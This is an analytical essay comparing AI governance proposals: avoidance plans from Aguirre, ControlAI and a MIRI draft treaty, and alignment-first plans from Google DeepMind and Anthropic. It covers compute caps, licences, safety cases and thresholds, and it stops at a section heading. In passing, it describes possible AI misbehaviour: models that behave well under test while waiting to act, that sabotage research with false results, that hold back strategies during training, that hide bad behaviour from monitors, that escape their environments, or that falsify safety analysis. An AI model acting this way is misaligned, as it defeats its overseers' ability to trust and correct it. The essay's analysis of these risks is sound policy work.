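# Safety requirements for permitted AI: superintelligence-avoidance plans compared with alignment-first plans

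## What counts as a safety requirement in the two kinds of plan?

Proposals for governing advanced AI differ on whether anyone should build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence-avoidance plan aims to prevent it, for some decades or until stated conditions hold, while people continue to build and use weaker AI. Under an alignment-first plan, developers keep building more capable systems with no such stopping point. They rely on showing that each system is safe, either because it is aligned (it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations unlike its training) or for some other reason. Both kinds of plan impose safety requirements, which specify what developers must show about a system before they may train or use it, as well as to whom, when and to what standard.

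Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes an avoidance plan. He traces the worst dangers to combining three properties: autonomy (acting without human direction), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (skill at them). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as having all three at or above the level of top human experts, and superintelligence as going beyond that. He wants an international ban on superintelligence, and heavy liability and licensing for AGI. The permitted AI, meaning the systems that an avoidance plan still allows, would mostly be what he calls Tool AI, which either lacks at least one of the three properties or stays under guaranteed human control. Humanity might choose to go further later, once the science and the institutions are ready. He thinks solving alignment would not be enough, because many of the risks would remain, including the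 concentration of power in a few companies.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind set out an alignment-first plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It covers AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They see no fundamental obstacle to AI surpassing human level and treat still more powerful systems as a serious possibility, but they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later work. They propose two layers of defence against a system that might act contrary to its developer's wishes. The developer trains the system to pursue the intended goal, then monitors and restricts it in case that training has failed. The researchers call this a roadmap rather than a solution. Any comparison has to allow for the fact that their plan is a company's research agenda, whereas Aguirre is drafting public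 rules.

### Compute, capability and alignment

A prohibition needs a limit that inspectors can check, and Aguirre bases his on computation. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations a developer uses to adjust a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, until the model performs well. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, or a 2 followed by 25 zeros. Aguirre would start with a compute cap, a legal limit, of 10²⁷ FLOP, fifty times the amount used for GPT-4.

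A second cap, of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, would limit how fast a finished system may run. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed only about 3×10¹⁵ FLOP per second to keep up with human thought, but that o3, an OpenAI model that works through long chains of reasoning before it answers, needed something like 10²⁰ to solve a set of abstract puzzles at human speed. He describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

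The count of operations is an even poorer guide to alignment, which concerns what a system does with its capabilities. Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes from misalignment. If an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance, that is a mistake, and a more capable system would make fewer of them. They class it as misalignment when a system gives its overseers a confident answer that survives their scrutiny, although it has the information that the answer is wrong, because the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to cover learned biases as well as deliberate deception. Greater capability would not fix misalignment and may well make it worse, since people find it harder to supervise a system the further its abilities exceed their own.

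Alignment and safety can come in any combination. A badly misaligned system may be too weak to do much damage, while a capable and perfectly obedient one may be dangerous if a criminal controls it. Calling a system "aligned" therefore always raises the question of whose wishes count. Aguirre distinguishes AI that is loyal to its user from AI that serves society at large. Between them are systems that mostly obey but refuse to break the law or hurt others. He also separates acting in line with people's wishes from caring about them. He uses "caring" to mean that people have good enough reason to trust the system with their lives in critical uses, not that it has feelings.

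### Safety cases

Engineers in other dangerous industries have a standard way to set out such reasons, called a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Aircraft and car makers later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting, and divides it into four components.

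The objectives of a safety case define what "safe enough" means. In an example from Buhl, Sett and colleagues, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments break this objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence, such as test results, expert judgement or mathematical proof, must support the smallest claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the reasoning holds. The example covers a model with a trillion parameters (weights), trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and open to anyone with a free online account. It also allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software used with the model. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer must write a new safety case. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

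One way to overturn it is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the system lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example for hacking. The threat is that the AI enables a technical non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. The developer chooses test tasks that stand in for this skill, runs the model on them and compares its score with an apprentice's. If the model scores no higher, the developer infers that it cannot lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

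That inference holds only if the tasks resemble real attacks and the testers have brought out everything the model can do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that testers train the model further on those tasks before concluding that it cannot do them. The model must also remain unable to do them for the whole period of use, while people modify it and write new software around it. The argument does not depend on what the system would do with greater powers, so an inability argument can be sound even for a thoroughly misaligned model, if the model is weak enough.

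In an alignment argument, the developer concedes that the system could cause the harm but claims that it would not. Clymer and colleagues call this "trustworthiness" and describe two steps. Evaluators first establish that the system behaves well in a wide variety of circumstances, and the developer then shows that the good behaviour will continue in use. The second step is harder because real use brings situations that no test included, and because a system might behave well under test while waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

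Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to fill in such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through a debate game. One AI breaks its argument for an answer into smaller claims, another assigns a probability to each, and the designers set the rewards so that honesty is the best strategy for both. The developer then has to defend four claims:

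1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. At that level of play, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, written ε.
4. An error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim requires a setting where a few bad decisions do little damage. The product ρk must be small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most damage any single decision can do and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining corrects the system. If a bad decision could do damage equal to at most a ten-thousandth of the total at stake, and retraining followed every hundred decisions, ρk would be a hundredth of the total. To keep ρ low, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues place the research agent in a data centre with no outside connection and reset the centre after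 each run of, say, twelve hours.

They do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. One gap in the first claim is that a system might avoid its most successful strategies during training so that they are never reinforced, and researchers have only early ideas for ruling this out. They also consider it debatable whether their sketch is an alignment argument at all, or partly a control argument, in which the developer claims that monitoring, confinement or similar measures would stop the harm even if the system attempted it.

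### The six parts of a requirement

A plan's author who wants AI to be "proven safe" has left most of the requirement open. At least six things need settling.

1. The property to be shown. A developer might have to show that a system cannot cause a harm, that it would not, or that safeguards would stop it. A rule can also settle for a stand-in, such as training compute below a certain figure.

2. The risk tolerated. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a period of use. If that period is a year, their figure is ten thousand times more permissive than the one in ten million above, although both are only illustrations and the two groups define the harm somewhat differently. Goemans and colleagues decline to set a number, because nobody can yet measure such risks reliably enough to compare them with one. Shah and colleagues leave it to society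 to decide which harms count as severe.

3. The strength of the evidence. Aguirre wants a guarantee to consist of a number, the probability of something happening, together with a reason to believe that number. He would accept much less from a developer who seeks lighter treatment only on the ground that a system uses little compute. Credible estimates of the compute would do.

4. Who judges. It could be the developer's own board, an outside auditor or a regulator. The same document may pass before one of them and fail before another.

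5. When the judgement falls. Most writers on AI safety cases have concentrated on the decision to release a finished system. Feakins and colleagues object that this departs from the practice of the industries that developed the method, where the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe to use, they argue, because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one step among many. For AI the main dividing line is between judgement before training and judgement before use.

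6. What happens on failure. A regulator might forbid the system or withdraw its certificate. The developer might instead remain free to proceed but face a stricter form of liability. Aguirre uses both kinds of consequence. He would prohibit any model above his compute caps, whereas his liability scheme works through safe harbours, conditions that release a developer from strict liability (liability without proof of fault) once a safety case shows that a system is, for instance, weak or narrow.

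A plan can be lenient on one of these parts and demanding on another. For example, Aguirre has a risk tier for systems strong in two of his three properties, such as a system that is highly general and highly skilled but has little autonomy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, assigned o3 to this tier. Aguirre would require the developer to register with a national authority in connection with training. Before release, the developer would need a safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, independent audits, and approval from the national authorities wherever people can use the model. He does not list evidence of alignment as a requirement for this tier, but he does for the next tier up, which covers AGI.

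Shah and colleagues would have accepted an inability argument for the models of early 2025, o3's generation. For a successor too capable for that argument, they would have the developer train for alignment and add supervision in case the training fails. Aguirre would accept any sound case that the risk is low, so he is less demanding about what must be shown. He is more demanding about who must agree, since Shah and colleagues treat governance as outside their scope and name no authority whose agreement is needed. Deciding which plan is less demanding overall would require weighing these differences against each other, and neither Aguirre nor Shah and colleagues explain how to do that.

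## What do superintelligence-avoidance plans require of the AI they permit?

Some calls for a ban on superintelligence, such as the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, contain no rules for the AI systems that would stay legal. Three avoidance plans do contain such rules. Aguirre wrote one, and ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies governments to prevent superintelligence, wrote another. The third is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also a non-profit.

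The three plans differ widely in how strict they are. If a company wanted to train a new model with as much computation as GPT-4, Aguirre's plan would require it to report the computation and perhaps make a safety case before release. ControlAI would require a licence before training starts. The MIRI treaty would make the training illegal.

### Aguirre's tiers

In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre sorts systems into tiers by how many of his three properties they have in a strong form. A system has strong autonomy if it can, or could easily be made to, perform many-step tasks or take complex actions that matter in the real world without much human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots meet this definition, but GPT-4 does not.

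A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope, handles tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. His examples are GPT-4 and MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games without knowing the rules in advance. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not qualify. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best or, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and o3 meet this standard, while GPT-4 and Siri do not.

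A developer's obligations depend on how many strong properties its AI system has. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes Aguirre's essay, proposed an earlier version of these tiers in 2023.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
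| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | Safety case that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level; independent audits; approval from national authorities wherever people can use the model |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | National authority's approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a bound on the risk, and also covers cybersecurity, controllability, a non-removable off-switch, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
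| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Ban, until states agree to lift the cap | Ban, until states agree to lift the cap |

The count gives some odd results with Aguirre's own examples. He lists MuZero, a program that plays games, under both strong generality and strong intelligence. That puts it in RT-2 beside o3, so its developer would have to commission independent audits. A self-driving car that drives as well as an expert would presumably be in RT-2 too. In a note to *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre recognises that the count can also place a system too low. He writes that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier, even if it is narrow and passive (barely able to act without a person). He does not suggest a lower tier for systems that are skilled, general and harmless.

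Aguirre asks for alignment at RT-3, so at least one avoidance plan requires it. But he only lists "alignment with human values" as one item among others, without giving a test for it or saying whose values count. He hopes the question will rarely come up, because he would make AGI developers so heavily liable that companies would choose not to build AGI until they could make it trustworthy.

The table and the chapter differ on when developers must provide the guarantee. In the chapter, the top licensing tier requires quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before development. In the table, the authority approves only a plan before training, and the guarantee comes before use. The difference matters by Aguirre's own reasoning, because he warns that a company that has built a system at great expense will be under enormous pressure to use it, and that others will be tempted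 to steal or leak it. He calls it dangerous to develop systems first and then decide whether they are deeply unsafe. Yet RT-2, which covers the most capable systems short of AGI, follows much the same order, with the developer registering, training the model, and making its case afterwards.

Aguirre counts computation broadly when applying the caps in RT-4. His total for a model includes the computation spent on preparing its data, on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and on any other AI whose output went into the training. It leaves out earlier computation only where a person has significantly changed the material. If a company spends 10²⁴ FLOP training a small model on the answers of a large one that took 9×10²⁶ FLOP to train, the small model counts as slightly over 9×10²⁶, just under the cap. Trial models that people reject on their own judgement do not count.

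Developers would report these totals starting at 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in use. The second threshold is about the speed of a thousand H100s, Nvidia's widely used AI chip. At first a good-faith estimate every quarter would be enough, and later each output would carry cryptographic proof of the computation behind it. Clusters that reach the speed threshold would also need a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, to regularly renew their permission to keep computing. If the governor grants permission in small enough amounts, it can switch off a model by declining to renew. An RT-2 system on such a cluster would therefore have something close to the off-switch that the table lists only under RT-3.

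Aguirre makes no exception for developers who publish their models' weights. He wants regulators to assume that users will remove any guardrail they can, and that even secret weights will spread unless security is very good. In another note he adds it would be wise to forbid some kinds of development, such as AI that replicates itself, improves itself autonomously or is built to escape. ControlAI makes prohibitions of this kind the core of its plan.

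### ControlAI's licences and prohibitions

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Countries would first pass domestic laws, then set up international institutions to protect those laws from rivalry between states and from rogue developers. Finally, scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and how to engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people could build transformative AI and keep control of it. Aguirre endorses this plan as well as his own. He describes it as more centralised, because it would channel all frontier development through a single international body, and expects it to need more political will.

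ControlAI has turned the first phase into briefs for particular governments. The British one, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would turn the UK's AI Security Institute from an advisory body into a regulator that issues three kinds of licence:

1. A training licence, for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is half of GPT-4's total. The applicant presents detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system whose risks prove unacceptable.

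2. A compute licence, for data centres and cloud providers that operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or roughly a hundred H100s. They must track their hardware and know who their customers are.

3. An application licence, for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model. Approval is automatic if the product does not significantly increase the model's capabilities.

In the American version of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, applicants for the third licence must also declare the purpose and the economic sector. ControlAI wants to stop a company from developing a dangerous general-purpose model and then seeking approval for a single narrow use.

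Four prohibitions come on top of the licences. They apply to every model, including those too small to need a licence. In the British brief, they are:

1. *No superintelligent AIs.* AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.

2. *No unbounded AIs.* Nobody should develop or deploy a system unless it is possible to make a robust safety case about its "capabilities of concern".

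3. *No environmental breakout.* AI systems must not escape their designated environments. Nor may they access outside systems or networks, even with authorisation, if the regulator considers the extent of the access unsafe by design.

4. *No AIs improving AIs.* No AI system should build another or make it better, above all where humans did not write the other system directly.

The first prohibition is stricter than its name suggests, because it would rule out a system only modestly better than people at general tasks, well short of superintelligence in the usual sense. Aguirre's RT-3 would allow such a system if its developer met the conditions. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, describes more clearly what ControlAI would like companies to build, which is "tool" or "narrow" AI for purposes such as cancer research,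 economic growth and national security.

The second prohibition comes closest to requiring alignment. A version of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* for other countries defines a safety case as robust arguments for why the AI "won't use" the capabilities of concern. A developer can meet that standard by arguing that the system lacks those capabilities. If the system has them, the developer must argue either that it is aligned or that a safeguard would prevent it from using them. The same rule is therefore harder to meet for a more capable system, such as a frontier model, than for a spam filter.

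ControlAI is less clear about the deadline. The British brief forbids developing a system without a safety case, so the case would have to exist before training. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which summarises its policies, ControlAI would have companies show that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities "before they run it". The difference is large. Before training, there is no system to test, and Scher and colleagues maintain that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do. On a strict reading of the British brief, then, almost no one could train a large general model. On the looser reading, a company could train it and keep it switched off until the evidence was ready. (In the American brief, a stray "cannot" reverses the rule, so that only systems without a possible safety case would be legal. ControlAI has it right in the submission to the US government.)

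The wording of the third prohibition is similarly inconsistent. In the British brief a system must not escape, while in the version for other countries it must not be *able* to escape. A system that could escape but doesn't would satisfy only the British wording. The rule on outside networks depends almost entirely on the regulator's discretion, since any AI agent that browses the web accesses external systems.

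A developer that broke a prohibition could lose its licences and its AI systems, and the regulator could pursue criminal charges. But none of the briefs explains how the regulator would detect a violation involving an unlicensed model. For small models, the prohibitions would work much like ordinary criminal law, which is mostly enforced after somebody notices a problem.

#### The ban on AI improving AI

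ControlAI hopes the fourth prohibition will keep the feedback loop of AI building better AI slow enough for people to supervise. The blogger starship006 (2024) finds the conditions in *A Narrow Path* mostly reasonable but considers this one extreme. The full plan rules out AI playing "a major role" in research or development to improve AI. It exempts trivial functions and a coding assistant that corrects typos, but prohibits a language model that trains itself by optimising parameters. Much ordinary programming falls between those examples.

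Starship006 mentions a function that searches automatically for good training settings, and would call it trivial. Many programmers also have an assistant draft code that they could have written themselves more slowly, and then edit it. It is unclear how much time the assistant must save before its role is major. AI companies would test the limits of the rule as far as they could, since research is their main activity. Starship006 therefore expects a rule that is either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful, and would prefer a less demanding plan built around control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold against an AI that tries to get round them.

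In a forum discussion of *A Narrow Path*, its authors replied that the policy applies only to "found systems", meaning AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation instead of writing it by hand. They said this greatly reduces the burden and exempts most innocuous software. A reader then asked whether the definition would cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, because optimisation produces the weights of all these systems. If so, the reader thought, the rule was still fairly onerous.

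The reader seems to me to have identified the weakness, and the reply leaves the original complaint standing as well.

 

The exemption for hand-written software covers programs that few people worried about, and it doesn't clarify what counts as "a major role". The restriction would also be a considerable burden, since Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some major technology companies claim AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. ControlAI's briefs go further than the full plan because they don't exempt trivial help. Read literally, they would even forbid some methods of training for alignment, such as the debate game from the previous section, in which AI systems argue with and score each other.

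Dropping the condition would cause another problem, because all three plans depend on something like it. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI progress before any system can automate AI research, and Aguirre would forbid autonomous self-improvement. In 2024, an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, suggested that no AI should improve itself or other AI without explicit human approval and assistance. This rule is a possible compromise, since engineers could keep their coding assistants. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) takes up the rule and proposes four minimum safeguards, but describes the criteria for meaningful human approval as unclear. The compromise is less burdensome, but it replaces one vague term, "major role", with another, "approval".

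### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. Their treaty regulates the training of AI far more closely than its use. A training run below 10²² FLOP needs no approval or monitoring. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, reach that total in roughly a week. The researchers write that models of this size have so far appeared innocuous.

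A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it in advance and give the treaty's technical body supervised access to all the code and training data. Inspectors representing the United States and China visit the facility, and both sides must approve the run in writing. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques from a whitelist. The technical body may ask for copies of the model during and after training, and it can order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which the treaty does not define. The developer has to show that the run is within the permitted size and uses familiar methods, but does not have to make a safety case.

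The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set this limit below the frontier of the time to leave a buffer against improvements in algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. The technical body can make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that its director-general deems safe, subject to a veto by either of the two leading countries. The treaty doesn't define "safe" for these exceptions, so the largest legal training runs would face its least specific requirement.

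Older models need separate treatment. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues do not think a ban on using these models would be feasible, so they would let people keep running them but limit further training to 10²³ FLOP, about 0.5% of the computation originally used to train GPT-4. Article IV sets this limit for each run and has no rule on whether successive runs are added together. Inspectors could refuse a suspicious series of runs above 10²² FLOP, but a series of smaller runs would not need approval.

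#### Running a model

Chip owners bear most of the duties on running AI. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a facility that its government has declared to the technical body. Owners can keep their data centres, but Article VII subjects the facilities to continuous checks. These may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, and repeat runs of declared work to verify the declaration. Inspectors can also require slow connections between chips, because training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must power it down.

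All this is meant to catch illegal training. Article VII does not require the operator to show that the model on the chips is safe, aligned or even tested. Scher and colleagues defend this light treatment on the grounds that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. They add that if someone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments will also have to use more invasive means to control its use.

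Article XIII of the treaty does provide for evaluations of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the notes on Article IV, these evaluations would help the technical body track any algorithmic progress that occurs despite the bans and adjust the compute limits to match. In Aguirre's scheme, by contrast, audits inform the decision whether to release a particular model.

#### Restrictions on research, and their cost

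A developer could comply with every compute limit and still violate the treaty by inventing a better training method. Article VIII restricts research that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI, sharply reduce the computation it needs, or enable training across unmonitored sites. It also covers the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, remains legal if it does not advance general abilities. Governments would verify the restrictions by interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors in high-risk organisations.

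Scher and colleagues would restrict research because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. They expect that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable even if it were possible. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but accept it here as the lesser evil. They also acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad and should exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

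Critics might worry that a government could abuse powers to track researchers and centralise chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarianism, but consider the present course far worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a reasonable answer to someone who prefers the present race, but it is less convincing to someone who prefers Aguirre's plan, which also aims to prevent superintelligence and places no comparable restrictions on research.

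### Judging the system or judging the training run

The compute limits of the three plans are easiest to compare side by side. Under the treaty, the technical body grants any exceptions.

| Training compute | Aguirre | ControlAI's briefs | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Depends on the tier | Four prohibitions, no training licence | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Depends on the tier | Four prohibitions, no training licence | Inspectors' approval, whitelisted methods |
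| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Depends on the tier | Four prohibitions, no training licence | Ban, with exceptions |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | Depends on the tier; developer reports the compute | Four prohibitions and a training licence | Ban, with exceptions |
| Above 10²⁷ | Ban | Four prohibitions and a training licence | Ban, with exceptions |

The ban in Scher and colleagues' treaty begins at a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and at a tenth of the level where ControlAI would start to require a training licence. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He sets his own above every model that existed when he wrote, so he needs tiers, audits and safety cases for systems built below it. Scher and colleagues do without most of these requirements, largely because their limit is so much lower. A low cap and a demanding safety case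 are partial substitutes, so we can't judge how cautious a plan is from its treatment of permitted systems alone.

Inspectors can apply a rule about training runs before the system exists, without having to decide what counts as strong autonomy, as a rule about capabilities would require. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, and use computation instead because it is available and measurable. But a computation limit cannot distinguish a dangerous small model from a harmless one. A virology system that Aguirre would move up a tier might take less than 10²² FLOP to train, in which case the treaty's inspectors would never look at it. A large self-driving model would need a special exception even if everyone agreed that it was no threat to humanity.

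A rule about systems can separate those two cases if the tests are good enough, but it is slower because the strongest evidence becomes available only after training. ControlAI combines the two approaches by using computation to decide who needs a training licence and then judging every system, whatever its size, against the prohibitions. Its regulator would therefore need good enough tests for many more models than the regulator in Aguirre's plan, where the two lowest tiers need no approval before training and often none before use.

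### When would the restrictions end?

All three plans leave room for more powerful AI later, and this is where the treaty brings in alignment. Scher and colleagues suggest four possible conditions for lifting the halt:

- a strong field of alignment research, with a record over several years of solving the problems it takes on;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
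- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a single AI project under global monitoring, which proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power. The details are open to debate, and the researchers do not propose numbers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar halt that would last until the field achieves "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk", and warns that this might take decades of dedicated research.

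Under Aguirre's proposal, the international agency could lower the compute caps to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if that seemed safe and advisable, for instance once developers could offer provable guarantees of safety. ControlAI leaves such decisions to the last phase of *A Narrow Path* and the science it hopes will emerge.

The treaty's conditions mostly concern the state of a whole field. A company with excellent evidence that its own model was safe would still be subject to the ban unless the technical body granted an exception. Aguirre would let an AGI developer make a safety case for an individual system, as long as the system stayed below the caps. Either the United States or China could also keep the treaty's restrictions in place, because its governing council acts only when both agree.

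The first condition may also be harder to satisfy than it looks. During the halt, alignment researchers could study older models, new ones trained below 10²⁴ FLOP, and any others the exceptions allowed. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, years of success with weaker systems would be limited evidence about stronger ones. The draft does not explain how researchers could get better evidence without building the systems the treaty forbids.

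## What do alignment-first plans require of more capable AI?

Under an alignment-first plan, developers learn about stronger systems by building them in steps, testing the model at each step and applying what they learn to the next. Shah and colleagues rely on an assumption they call approximate continuity, which is that general capability will rise without large jumps if developers add computation and research effort gradually. The steps can follow each other quickly as long as each one is small. Shah and colleagues think that a single step from a chatbot to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely cause some major problem that nobody had foreseen.

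If capabilities grow smoothly with scale, an alignment method only has to work for those that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and researchers can look for its flaws as they go. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear too late for that. Smooth growth doesn't settle the dispute, because a model's skill at deception could increase gradually and still eventually exceed what its testers can detect.

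Alignment-first plans therefore depend heavily on what a developer must show before taking the next step. AI companies set out these requirements in frontier safety policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve such policies.

### Google DeepMind's tests

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind bases its misuse safeguards on how capable a model is. Its researchers set a test score above which severe misuse becomes plausible. They add no safeguards to a model that scores lower, arguing that it lacks the ability to enable such misuse (an "inability argument"). If a model scores higher, they train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, restrict access and protect its weights from theft.

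The developer must then argue that the safeguards are good enough. Shah and colleagues propose having a red team, testers who play the attacker, try to get dangerous help from the model. Real attackers may try much harder, so the red team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. Its results show how hard it is to reach the dangerous capability. Nobody yet has a good way to convert that difficulty into a level of risk, so the developer must judge what is adequate.

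Misalignment is harder to test for, because someone has to recognise the bad behaviour. Once a system is more capable than its overseers, Shah and colleagues would use amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. The developer trains the model on those judgements and looks for situations where the model needs more of them. The researchers warn against also training the model on alarms from the systems that monitor it, because it might learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

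Shah and colleagues chose these methods partly because they find it plausible that developers will have powerful AI by 2030. They favour techniques that fit into current training over approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees that may not be ready in time. Aguirre would hold AGI back until its developer could offer a guarantee, whereas Shah and colleagues accept rougher evidence because they are planning for AGI to arrive with or without one.

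### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is more specific about what would trigger stronger requirements. It sets four capability thresholds and, for each one, distinguishes what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Capability | What every frontier developer should argue | What Anthropic plans on its own |
|---|---|---|
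| Helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model | Keep its present filters, access controls and security, or better ones |
| Lets a well-funded team make novel weapons of this kind without a world-leading specialist | The same, for well-resourced attackers | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on the threats |
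| Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | The AI will not carry out such sabotage | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk |
| Automates AI research, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Attackers backed by leading states, company insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Security research; logs of all critical AI development; alignment assessments; reports with outside review |

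Alignment matters most for sabotage and automated research. Anthropic expects the sabotage threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. While the risk is merely plausible, the developer can make a simple argument that relies heavily on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would combine several kinds of evidence, such as evidence that the model cannot commit sabotage unnoticed, that staff restrict and monitor its work, or that it has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic asks for "some combination" of these, so a developer could still rely mainly on something other than alignment.

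The threshold for automated research is more exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost. Anthropic would also count it as crossed if AI capabilities started to improve at double the previous rate, plausibly because of automation. Suppose that better algorithms and more computation normally make training nine times as effective each year. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Anthropic would not count a case in which AI tools only kept progress steady while other sources of progress weakened.

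At that level, a developer should argue that nobody has trained dangerous goals into its models, deliberately or by accident, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence for this because AI systems might by then do much of the safety analysis and could falsify it.

It is hard to tell when a model reaches the threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model could automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that it was becoming difficult to rule this level out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Later in the year the company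 told investors that it might soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It had not found that any current model reached this threshold, but it admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice acceleration.

#### Who decides, and what happens on failure

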